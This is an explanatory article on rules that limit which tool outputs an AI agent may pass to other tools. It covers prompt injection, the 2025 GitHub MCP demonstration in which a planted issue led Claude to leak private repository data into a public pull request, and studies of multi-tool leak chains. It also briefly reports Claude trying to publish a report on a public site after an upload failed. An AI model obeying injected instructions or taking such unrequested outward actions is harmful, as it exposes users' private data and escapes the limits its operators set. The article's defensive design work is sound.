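# Rules for which tools an AI agent may feed into which others

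## Why permission for each tool does not settle what may flow between them

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the client, runs in a loop. The client stores the conversation and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Each action is a call to a tool, a function that might read a file, query a database or send an email. Some tools are part of the client. Others are on separate servers, which many clients reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools.

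An administrator can permit or withhold each tool, but this does not determine what the agent may do with a tool's output, such as whether it may put a customer's record into a chart or a chart into an email. A tool-chaining rule specifies whether the output of one tool, the source, may reach or influence a call to another tool, the sink.

Suppose an office agent has five tools. `fetch_page` returns the text of a web page, `read_customer` returns a customer's private record, `make_chart` draws a chart, `post_internal` writes to the company chat, and `send_email` mails people outside the company. The administrator has approved all five because each has an ordinary use. She wants to allow customer records in charts and internal chat but never in outside emails, and she never wants web text to determine an email's recipient or contents. No combination of five on-off permissions can express these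 rules. Switching off `send_email` would satisfy both, but it would also block every email that involves neither a customer record nor a web page.

The gap was known by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguished control over who receives information from control over what the recipient does with it. Their example was a tax advisor who may see a client's income but may not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that few computer systems at the time kept such restrictions, or "strings," on information, and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

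### How one tool's result reaches the next call

The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle for tools that the client runs:

1. The client sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, with the arguments each one takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool and values for its arguments.
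3. The client runs the tool.
4. The client sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops asking for tools.

The tools become connected at step 4. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where the client appends each tool's output to the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. When the office agent composes an email, the model's input therefore still contains the customer record from six calls earlier and any web page the agent has fetched. The model writes every new argument from the whole of this growing text, called the context, so data from `read_customer` can reach `send_email` even though nothing links the two tools directly.

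Some data can pass between tools before the client is able to intervene. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and page fetching, on its own servers, and several of these calls may feed one another before the client receives any response. A rule enforced in the client would apply too late. Long conversations create a different problem. When a Codex session nears the model's context limit, the client replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Bolin explains that one of these is an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but that the client cannot read.

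### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A tool's result can contain instructions as well as facts. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to prepare for a meeting with a customer. The agent reads the customer's record and then fetches the customer's website, where someone has hidden an instruction for AI assistants to email the account details to a certain address. If the model complies, the client makes three calls, all to approved tools and all on the employee's authority.

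This is prompt injection, in which the model takes text in the data it reads as an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call it indirect when the text arrives through outside content such as a web page, an email or a tool's result. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep instructions and data separate, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

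Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an automated check on each tool call, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model outside the comparison, so an attacker who tunes a page to the model in use might do better. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. The same post describes an internal incident in which the upload of a report to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check stopped it.

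Security engineers call the underlying fault the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a timesharing company's compiler that had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using.

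The office agent is in a similar position. It acts with the employee's authority over records and email, and strangers may have written part of the text that steers it. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler an unforgeable token that both named a file and authorised writing to it, so the user's token could never open the billing file. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that any comparable solution exists for it.

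### Why a transfer is hard to observe

An administrator who wants to keep customer records out of emails cannot rely on searching the emails for text from those records. Suppose `read_customer` returns that a firm owes 48,200 euros. A text search will catch an email with "48,200" in it but miss one that says "they are roughly a year behind on their fees", which leaks the same fact. It will also miss an email that contains nothing from the record but is curt instead of friendly because the model had just read about the debt.

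*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on tracing what agents do, treats the limits of logs as a central theme. A client can record directly which tool ran, what it took in and what it returned. But reading the log is not enough to establish whether one result shaped an argument to a later tool call, because that depends on whether the argument would have been different without the result. To find out, one has to replay the run, remove the result and compare, inject a fault, or track the flow of information throughout. The order of events does not prove influence by itself, and the model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence because a model can act on something it never mentions.

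Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, had given a mathematical form of this limit in 2000. He considered monitors, meaning mechanisms that watch the steps of a run and halt it before it breaks a rule. Let Π be the set of all runs a system can produce. A monitor can enforce a policy P only if there is some test p on single runs such that

P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π.

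The condition requires that each run can be judged in isolation, that a breach shows up after finitely many steps, and that no later step can undo it. Information flow fails the first requirement. Suppose the agent signs off with "Regards" to customers in debt and "Warm regards" to everyone else. Anyone who knows the pattern can tell from the sign-off whether a customer is in debt, but a monitor looking at one email that ends in "Regards" cannot tell whether anything leaked. That depends on how the email would have ended for a customer without debts, which is a different run.

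So a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, which blocks the flow along with some innocent behaviour. Schneider's example is "No Send after FileRead". The monitor starts in a state that allows every action. The first file read moves it to a second state, in which any attempt to send a message ends the run. This keeps the contents of a file from leaving in a message, but it also blocks a lunch invitation written after the file was opened. The practical question for every design is how much innocent behaviour its rule blocks. The theorem covers only monitors that watch a run in progress, so it doesn't apply to a mechanism that analyses the program beforehand. But an ordinary agent offers little to analyse, because the model generates each step during the run.

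### Sessions, order and arguments

A tool-chaining rule can work at three levels, which differ in how much the enforcing program has to know.

The coarsest rule restricts which tools may share a session, meaning one continuous run with one accumulated context. If `send_email` never shares a session with `read_customer` or `fetch_page`, the administrator gets both her wishes whatever the model writes. She would have two agents. One reads the web and the records, draws charts and posts to the chat, and the other draws charts, posts to the chat and sends email. Enforcing the rule requires only the list of tools. However, nobody can look up a customer and email a supplier in one session, and the separation fails if anything else, such as a shared memory, carries text from one agent to the other.

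An order rule applies Schneider's example. All five tools share a session, and `send_email` stays available until the first call to `read_customer` or `fetch_page`, after which the client refuses it. An employee can now send the email first and look up the customer second. David C passes on a principle of this type from an online discussion, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The anonymous author of a web page has no right to send mail from the office, so the agent has none either after `fetch_page`. Taken literally, the principle would make the agent lose most of its tools after a single page, because that author also has no right to read customer records or post in the company chat.

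The most detailed kind of rule governs which data or influence may reach each argument of a tool call. For example, a rule might say that the recipient of an email must come from the user and that the body may contain nothing derived from a customer record. This kind of rule is closest to what the administrator meant, but it requires the client to track where each value came from, which the ordinary loop does not do. Sometimes this level of detail is necessary because the tool's name may not determine whether a call is safe. Anthropic gives the example of a push, the command that uploads code to a repository, which is routine if the repository is the team's private one and a leak if it is public.

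### The twenty pairs

Five tools make twenty ordered pairs of source and sink. The table shows the administrator's two wishes and marks as open every pair she has not mentioned.

| Source ↓ / Sink → | `fetch_page` | `read_customer` | `make_chart` | `post_internal` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | – | open | open | open | forbid |
| `read_customer` | open | – | allow | allow | forbid |
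| `make_chart` | open | open | – | open | open |
| `post_internal` | open | open | open | – | open |
| `send_email` | open | open | open | open | – |

Her wishes settle four of the twenty pairs. She would surely allow some of the other sixteen, such as `make_chart` into `post_internal`, since she wants charts so that colleagues can look at them. Others are risky in ways that are easy to miss. Feeding customer data into `fetch_page` can leak it, even though the tool seems only to bring information in. If an agent requests a page whose address ends in a customer's phone number, whoever runs the site receives the number. Even the bottom row can pass on outside text, because the delivery notice that `send_email` returns may include text written by an outside mail server when a message bounces.

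Whether a chart may be emailed depends on the data that went into it, which the table cannot record because each entry covers only a pair of tools. The administrator has expressly allowed records to go into charts. If the table also allows `make_chart` to feed into `send_email`, which seems harmless on its own, a customer's payment history can leave the company as a picture.

The table is also too coarse to allow some legitimate flows. A customer's email address is part of the customer's record, so if the table forbids passing output from `read_customer` to `send_email`, the agent cannot look up the address of a customer it has to write to, and the employee must type it in.

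### Default deny

The client needs a default for the sixteen open pairs. Under default deny, it refuses any pair that no rule expressly allows. The classic argument for this is the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, access is based on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so denying access by default is safer. They added that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, while an error in one that excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

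Both points apply to pairs of tools. If the administrator lists allowed pairs and forgets to let charts into the chat, she will hear about it the same afternoon from someone whose chart will not post. If she lists forbidden pairs instead and forgets `read_customer` into `fetch_page`, she may never find out. She is almost certain to forget some pairs, because their number grows as n(n−1). Five tools make 20 pairs, six make 30, and fifty make 2,450. Tools also arrive without review, since an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a conversation. Bolin mentions this in passing, out of concern that it makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Under default deny, a new tool cannot send data to other tools or receive data from them until someone writes a rule for it.

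The case against restricting how tools are combined is that restrictions get in the way of people's work. Isolating an agent's tools is safe but high-maintenance, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs configuring. The usual compromise is to ask the user whenever no rule applies, but the evidence suggests this is a poor safeguard. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, though that figure alone shows little because most of the commands are probably harmless. In a more informative controlled study, Anthropic had an outside vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

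Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. I would still not expect people to do better on prompts about data flows, which require a harder judgement than prompts about single commands. The study is evidence against asking people, but not against refusing outright. It did not test whether people would put up with refusals, and the company's other data are discouraging. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking, in most cases one so broad that it effectively allowed anything.

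A further objection, one of principle, comes from Massacci, who argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that refusing access may no longer suffice as the safe default once computers control cars and planes. This hardly matters for the office agent, because an unsent email rarely hurts anyone, but it would matter for an agent that passes sensor readings to an alarm.

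The best reply to the complaint about blocked work is that an administrator doesn't have to write 2,450 entries. She can sort the fifty tools into four groups, such as web, private, internal and outside, and write rules for the twelve ordered pairs of groups, plus four for transfers within a group. A new tool stays cut off until someone assigns it to a group, which is the only decision it needs. These rules are also closer to how she thinks. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users who must translate their protection goals into a radically different specification language will make errors, and "no private data to the outside" needs very little translation.

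She can also attach the rules to data instead of tools. A label records how secret or how trustworthy a piece of data is. She could label everything from `read_customer` "customer" and everything from `fetch_page` "web", have `make_chart` copy the labels of its inputs to each chart, and have `send_email` refuse data with either label. The agent then couldn't email a chart of a customer's payments, but it could email a chart of figures that the employee typed in. The table could not distinguish these two cases. ADEPT, an early system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, worked similarly. It tracked the classification of all the input to a file and gave the output the highest classification among them.

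Groups and labels cut the number of decisions, but each decision affects more tools, so getting it right matters more. An MCP server can annotate its own tools, for example as "read-only", but the annotation is an unverified claim. Some tools also belong in more than one group. Many customer records have a notes field where staff paste in the customer's own messages, so `read_customer` would return text that is both private and written by an outsider, and it would need both labels.

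## The GitHub server demonstration of 2025: a leak made of permitted calls

In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a demonstration of an agent leaking private data through calls its permissions allowed. The agent was Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus and connected to GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which are either public or private. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, typically a bug report, on a public repository.

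The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones holding personal projects and details about the owner. They filed an issue on the game that contained instructions aimed at AI agents. Then they asked Claude, as the owner might, to look at the game's open issues. Claude used the server's tools for three things:

1. It read the issues on the public repository, including the planted one.
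2. It read data from the private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request, meaning a proposed change to a project, on the public repository and put private information in it.

The pull request was on a public repository, so anyone could read the names of private projects, the owner's salary, and the owner's plan to move to South America. The researchers used their own demonstration repositories for this proof of concept, so no one's data was stolen.

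No call exceeded the agent's permissions. The server works through the user's account, as heise online noted in *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, so the agent could reach the private repositories just as the owner could. The researchers found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call, but the researchers wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. An attentive owner might have noticed something when the agent asked to read a repository she hadn't mentioned, or when it submitted the pull request. It would be unwise to count on either, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command.

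Choosing the tools more carefully would not have helped much. The repository name is an argument, so the tool that reads the Pacman code can also read a private project. A table of tool pairs like the one for the office agent would have a single entry for "read a file, then open a pull request", which covers both the leak and ordinary bug fixes.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

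Three weeks later Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. GitHub's server supplied all three by letting an agent read private repositories, read issues written by strangers and publish data in a pull request.

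The way out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. Here is how the condition applies to the office agent's five tools:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | no | yes | yes, through the address it requests |
| `read_customer` | yes | yes, in the notes field | no |
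| `make_chart` | no | no | no |
| `post_internal` | no | no | no |
| `send_email` | no | yes, in bounce messages | yes |

`fetch_page` and `read_customer` together meet the condition, even without `send_email`. Moving email into a separate session is therefore not enough, because an agent with the other two tools can still send a customer's phone number to a stranger's website. She would have to keep `read_customer` apart from both `fetch_page` and `send_email`.

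The condition covers only theft by outsiders. An agent can publish a confidential report by mistake with no untrusted text involved, and an injected instruction to delete files can work without private data or a way to send data out.

Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely, because nobody knows how to stop injection reliably. He is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. His advice is safe but restrictive, since an assistant that can read and send its owner's mail already has the full combination.

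### Searching a tool set for toxic flows

Checking five tools by hand is easy. For larger sets, Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis in July, by which time the company had become the research division of the security firm Snyk. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would lead to a security violation, such as the one in the GitHub demonstration. The analysis has two stages:

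1. It builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent could use its tools. Each tool carries properties, such as how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out.
2. It searches the graph for sequences that would cause a violation, scores them and warns the user.

According to the announcement, one must consider every possible combination of tools. Five tools have 32 combinations, counting the empty one, and fifty have about 10<sup>15</sup>. The search can be much smaller for Willison's condition, because adding a tool to a dangerous set never makes it safe, and no more than three tools are needed to supply the three properties. The program can mark each tool with its properties and look for at least one tool with each property, which takes 150 judgements for fifty tools.

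Those judgements are the weak point. A program that misses the notes field in `read_customer` will treat the record as trusted text. The announcement gives no scoring formula or error rate, and it comes from a company promoting its own scanner. Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), called toxic flow analysis a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but rated it "Assess". A warning also doesn't block an unsafe path, so someone still has to remove a tool or write a rule.

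### How common the problem is

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest count of risky tools, based on 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. The researchers sorted the tools by properties close to Willison's: taking in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. A language model selected 5,666 candidates based on the tools' descriptions. The researchers then ran the candidates in a real client, and three reviewers checked the results. This confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of all those collected) on 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one of the properties.

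A tool can count toward the 8.7% without being defective. For example, one that fetches web pages counts because that is its job. Of the confirmed tools, 487 could take in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, but only two could do all three. The danger therefore arises almost entirely from installing several tools together, and inspecting them one at a time cannot reveal it. The count may be low because about 30% of the servers needed credentials that were hard to get.

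Zhao and colleagues tested whether such combinations leak in practice. They built ten chains of three tools each and ran every chain ten times in the coding program Cursor, with its default automatic model selection and no confirmation prompts. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 trials, and nine of the ten chains leaked at least once. The tools in the remaining chain had little to do with one another.

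They also tested a single chain on six named models. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku leaked less often. The choice of model therefore made a large difference, at least when the attack texts did not change between attempts.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a different kind of flaw, in which an attacker's text ends up in a command, code, a web request, a page template or a database query. The study covered 20 popular open-source agent applications, all running GPT-5.1, with 998 tools between them. Its program found 199 tools that use data they receive in one of these ways, traced back to the tools that could supply the data, and ran the agent to test each suspected flaw. It confirmed 365 flaws across 19 of the applications, and 302 of those flaws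 needed more than one tool.

Testing each tool separately would therefore have missed about five flaws in six. But the 365 flaws end in at most 199 tools, so some must end in the same tool, and one repair could fix several. None of them is a data leak. In 225 cases the attacker was the user, and only the other 140 started from outside content, as the GitHub demonstration did.

The study also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on GPT-5's perfect score. In a sample of 100 confirmed flaws, the first version of an attack worked in 18.2% of trials, and varied versions worked in 88.6%. The sample contained only flaws that the program had already triggered, so the second figure does not estimate how often attacks succeed in general. But the results do show that a model's refusal of one version is little evidence that it will refuse the next.

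In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is always the user, who leads the agent through two to six calls, of which only the last is openly harmful. Across 483 simulated cases, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against eight models: GPT-4.1 and its mini version, Qwen3-32B, two Llama models and three from Mistral. All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026.

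The setup favoured the attacker. The researchers wrote the earlier turns of each conversation, so the model under test had no chance to refuse them. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked. When the attacker had to navigate live MCP servers, on 32 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the attack success rate was 35.5%. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before each call cut first-turn success in the simulated cases from 87.4% to 58.6%, but success was back up to 86.7% by the third turn.

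In one of the paper's examples, a few ordinary file operations destroy the only copy of a document. No private data leaks, so a rule about which tools may receive another tool's output would not prevent the loss. Preventing it requires a rule about the state of the files.

### One repository per session

For the GitHub leak, Invariant Labs proposed that an agent may work with only one repository in a session. The company's rule language, Guardrails, expresses this as a pattern to look for in the trace, the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Here is the rule with shorter names, where `REPO_ACTIONS` stands for the company's list of tools that act on repositories:

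```
raise "One repository per session" if:
    (a: ToolCall) -> (b: ToolCall)
    a.function.name in REPO_ACTIONS
    b.function.name in REPO_ACTIONS
    a.function.arguments["repo"] != b.function.arguments["repo"] or
        a.function.arguments["owner"] != b.function.arguments["owner"]
```

- The `raise` line reports a violation with this message if everything below it holds.
- The arrow line looks for two tool calls, `a` and `b`, with `a` earlier in the trace. Other events may lie between them.
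- The next two lines require both tools to be on the list, so a call to an email tool can never match.
- The last condition requires the calls to name different repositories. It compares owners too because two people can each have a repository called "pacman".

In the demonstration, the agent's first call named the public game repository. The rule would have matched as soon as the agent requested a private repository, so private data would never have entered the context, regardless of how the attacker worded the issue or whether the model followed the instructions in it.

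The rule doesn't distinguish private repositories from public ones, so it stops a programmer from comparing two public projects or copying a function from a public library into private code. It can also miss leaks. If an agent reads one private repository and then emails its contents to a stranger, the rule doesn't apply because only one repository is involved. A tool that searches all the user's repositories at once might take a query but no repository name, so the rule would have nothing to compare.

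### The office agent's rules

The administrator's two wishes fit the same notation:

```
raise "No outside email after a customer record" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out is tool:read_customer
    call is tool:send_email

raise "No outside email after a web page" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out is tool:fetch_page
    call is tool:send_email
```

These rules start from a tool's output because the output puts a record or a page into the context. If the model asks to read a record and send an email in the same reply, it has written the email before seeing the record, so the first rule rightly does not apply.

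Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* is the part of the manual that covers the arrow, but the arrow tests only order. It doesn't establish that any data moved. The consequences are easiest to see in particular runs:

| Run | The two rules | What she would want |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record, email its contents in other words | block | block |
| Read a record, draw a chart, email the chart | block | block |
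| Read a record, email a supplier about lunch | block | allow |
| Email a supplier, then read a record | allow | allow |
| Read a record, request a web address containing the customer's phone number | allow | block |

A text search or the table of pairs could miss the leaks in the first two runs. An order rule catches both because the record stays in the trace whatever the agent does next. The lunch email fails for the same reason. In the last run, the rules miss a leak because nobody thought to write one treating `fetch_page` as a sink.

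One way to let the lunch email through is to add a condition on content. A sample rule from Invariant Labs forbids `send_email` after `get_website` only if a detector scores the page above a threshold for prompt injection. This blocks fewer innocent emails, but its reliability depends on the detector. In its account of the GitHub demonstration, the company says that many off-the-shelf detectors fail to catch that attack.

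### From forbidden to allowed sequences

A list of forbidden sequences allows any unlisted sequence by default. The GitHub rule is only partly an exception. It refuses any repository after the first without needing a list of bad ones, but it ignores any tool missing from `REPO_ACTIONS`, including tools GitHub adds later.

The remedy is to negate the condition. Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* does this for a single argument, with a rule that stops any email whose recipient does not match the company's own domain. The same move works for pairs of tools. As a sketch in the same notation:

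```
raise "No rule allows this pair" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    not (
        (out is tool:read_customer and call is tool:make_chart) or
        (out is tool:read_customer and call is tool:post_internal) or
        (out is tool:make_chart and call is tool:post_internal)
    )
```

An employee can now look up a customer, draw a chart and post it to the company chat. The agent can no longer put the phone number in a web address, because `read_customer` followed by `fetch_page` is not on the list. This prevents the leak even though the administrator never thought of it.

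The inverted rule is stricter than it looks. The arrow compares each new call with every earlier output, so if *S* is the set of tools that have already returned something in the session and *A* is the list of allowed pairs, the agent may call tool *b* only if

(*a*, *b*) ∈ *A* for every *a* in *S*.

Suppose she adds `make_chart` followed by `send_email` to the list so that people can email harmless charts. They still can't email a chart of customer payments, because the record's output is also in *S* and the list doesn't allow `read_customer` followed by `send_email`.

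But the employee also can't look up a second customer, because the list doesn't include `read_customer` followed by `read_customer`. The employee can't return to the records after drawing a chart either, unless the administrator allows that pair too. *S* only grows within a session, so each new tool the agent uses can block others but never unblock one. After a single call to `fetch_page`, this list allows no further calls, and the employee has to start a new session.

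## Microsoft Power Platform: administrators sort connectors into groups that may not mix

Under a list of allowed sequences, using one tool can block an agent from using others for the rest of the session. A simpler rule sets in advance which tools one agent may have, and administrators of Microsoft's Power Platform already write such rules. Employees ("makers" in Microsoft's terms) use the platform to build apps, automated workflows ("flows") and, in Copilot Studio, AI agents. These reach other services through connectors, which are ready-made wrappers around a service's programming interface.

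An administrator writes a data policy that sorts connectors into three groups: Business, Non-Business and Blocked. Connectors may share data only with others in the same group, and nobody can use a Blocked connector. Microsoft's *Connector classification* gives the example of a policy with SharePoint and Salesforce in Business and Gmail in Non-Business. A maker can build a flow that uses SharePoint and Salesforce, but not one that uses SharePoint and Gmail. Microsoft says that the names Business and Non-Business are only labels and that only the grouping matters.

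The platform enforces the groups by checking which connectors each app, flow or agent contains, without tracking data. This is the coarsest kind of tool-chaining rule, and it applies regardless of the model's output.

The two usable groups form a partition, meaning that every connector belongs to exactly one group. All of an agent's tools come from the same group, so using one never blocks another. An employee can look up a second customer or go back to the records after drawing a chart. But a partition can express only some rules. If data may pass from *a* to *b*, it may also pass from *b* to *a*, and if *a* may mix with *b* and *b* with *c*, then *a* may mix with *c*.

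### Several policies at once

Makers build in separate workspaces called environments, and several policies can apply to the same one. If any of them blocks a connector, nobody can use it there. Otherwise, two connectors may appear together only if every policy puts them in the same group. Writing *g<sub>p</sub>*(*c*) for the group that policy *p* gives to connector *c*, an agent may combine *c* and *d* only if

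*g<sub>p</sub>*(*c*) = *g<sub>p</sub>*(*d*) ≠ Blocked for every policy *p*.

Each extra policy can double the number of groups. In Microsoft's example, three policies create eight possible groups for ten connectors, and five of the groups are occupied. The first policy alone would allow 40 of the 90 ordered pairs of connectors, and the three together allow 12. Microsoft 365 Outlook is in a group by itself because it is the only connector that all three policies classify as Business. Microsoft recommends using as few policies as possible.

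### The office agent in groups

Suppose each of the office agent's five tools is a separate connector. Going by the group names, `read_customer`, `make_chart` and `post_internal` seem to belong in Business, and `fetch_page` and `send_email` in Non-Business. A group of *k* connectors allows *k*(*k*−1) ordered pairs, so this grouping allows 6 + 2 = 8 of the 20 possible pairs. These include the two transfers the administrator asked for, but also `fetch_page` into `send_email`, which she forbade.

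Two groups are not enough for even five tools, because she can separate the web from email only by putting `fetch_page` in the same group as the records. That grouping allows 12 pairs, including `read_customer` into `fetch_page`, which can send a customer's phone number out in a web address.

She gets a third group by keeping the first policy and adding a second that puts everything except `send_email` in Business. Only the records, charts and chat are then in the same group under both policies, so the web and email are each on their own.

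| Grouping | Pairs open | Unwanted pairs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Records, charts, chat / web, email | 8 | web into email |
| Records, charts, chat, web / email | 12 | records into web |
| Records, charts, chat / web / email | 6 | none |

The third grouping is safe, but it blocks twelve pairs she never asked to forbid. An employee who reads on a website that a firm has moved can't have the same agent look up that firm's record. Carrying a name from the web to the records reveals nothing to outsiders, unlike a transfer in the opposite direction. A rule about order could let the agent fetch the page and read the record, then block further fetches, but a partition must allow both directions or neither. Ordered secrecy levels would also allow one-way transfers, since data could move up but not down. According to a Microsoft notice, a separate one-way control can stop sensitive text in a Copilot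 prompt from going to an external web search.

Grouping also causes problems for tools that several agents need. `make_chart` can belong to only one group, so an agent that sends email can't draw even a harmless chart. She can get around this by using two environments with different policies, one for agents that read records and one for agents that send email, and allowing `make_chart` in both.

Any connectors in the same group may mix, which matters more as the groups grow. Splitting 50 connectors into two equal groups still allows 1,200 of the 2,450 ordered pairs. An administrator who adds one more connector to a group of 25 allows another 50 pairs with a single decision.

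### When the check runs

Copilot Studio checks an agent for policy violations while the maker is building it. If it finds one, it shows an error banner and disables the Publish button. The maker can download a spreadsheet that lists the policy and the connector that violates it, and take it to the administrator.

A policy change can also put a published agent in violation. According to Microsoft's *Data policies*, the platform passes a new policy down to each environment, evaluates the apps, flows and agents there, and suspends any that violate it. It also disables existing connections to a blocked connector. The process usually takes less than an hour but can take up to 24 hours in extreme cases, and a forbidden combination may keep running in the meantime.

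When someone chats with a suspended agent, it replies that "something unexpected happened" and gives the error code `DataLossPreventionViolation`, as Microsoft's *Troubleshoot data loss prevention policy enforcement for Copilot Studio* shows. An employee who sees this can't tell which combination of connectors caused it.

### New connectors and default deny

According to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*, every maker can use every connector if no administrator has written a data policy. A new policy initially puts all connectors in the same group, Non-Business, so it forbids nothing.

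Each policy also has a default group for connectors that Microsoft adds to the platform later. This is initially Non-Business, which gives partial protection. If Microsoft added a connector for text messages, an agent could combine it with anything else in Non-Business but not with the customer records.

Setting the default group to Blocked makes the policy default deny for new connectors, so no agent can use one until an administrator has assigned it to a group. The exception is core connectors that data policies cannot block, such as Outlook, Teams and SharePoint. If Microsoft adds another of these, it goes into Non-Business instead.

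Microsoft advises against changing the default group and tells administrators to move new services by hand after evaluating them. Blocking by default can interrupt work. Microsoft's *Desktop flows suspended due to policy violations* describes a case in which the company introduced new connectors for desktop flows, which automate programs on a PC. If the default group was Blocked, the new connectors went into it as soon as an administrator edited the policy, and the platform suspended every desktop flow under that policy, even though the administrator had not changed those flows. The troubleshooting page for agents gives a similar warning about outages.

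Some organisations accept that risk. The *DLP Policy* for NHS.net Connect, a service of Britain's National Health Service, blocks every new connector to avoid data theft, though staff can request exceptions. Devaney's *8 Power Platform DLP Policy Best Practices* also recommends Blocked as the default group in the default environment, where anyone with a standard licence can build, many of them without training. That seems the better choice there, since an untrained maker's experiment can usually wait for a review. Microsoft's advice is easier to defend in an environment that runs a company's daily business.

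Even when Blocked is the default group, the policy denies individual connectors rather than pairs of connectors. Once an administrator moves a connector from Blocked to another group, it may be combined with every connector in that group.

### Websites, HTTP calls and MCP servers

Makers can also attach knowledge sources to a Copilot Studio agent as reference material. Data policies cover these through separate entries for SharePoint and OneDrive, public websites, and documents. Other entries cover event triggers, which start an agent without a human prompt, and the channels where makers can publish, such as Teams, WhatsApp and Facebook. Channels matter because an agent that reads customer records and chats with anyone on a public website can leak those records in its answers, even without an email tool.

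Plain HTTP calls count as a connector too. An agent violates the policy if HTTP is in a different group from its other connectors. An administrator can filter the addresses that HTTP calls may reach, but Microsoft notes that the filter works only when the maker has entered a fixed address. By that description, it would not cover an address that the model composes during the run, the kind of address through which `fetch_page` could leak a phone number.

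Copilot Studio reaches MCP servers through connectors, so policies cover them too. Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* explains that a policy regulating the connector also regulates the server and its tools. An administrator can therefore group the server only as a whole. If a single MCP connector provided the GitHub tools from the 2025 demonstration, no grouping could separate reading a private repository from opening a public pull request. The maker decides whether to switch off individual tools.

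The grouping rules are weaker for servers that makers add themselves. When a maker enters a server's address in the setup wizard, Copilot Studio creates a custom connector in the background, according to Microsoft's *Five Minutes to Your First MCP Connector in Copilot Studio*. Policies for a single environment put unclassified custom connectors in the default group. Policies for a company's whole installation (its "tenant") instead match custom connectors against a list of web addresses, and the last rule in the list applies to any address not yet matched. In a new policy, this last rule is set to "Ignore", so agents may combine an unmatched connector with both Business and Non-Business connectors unless another policy classifies it.

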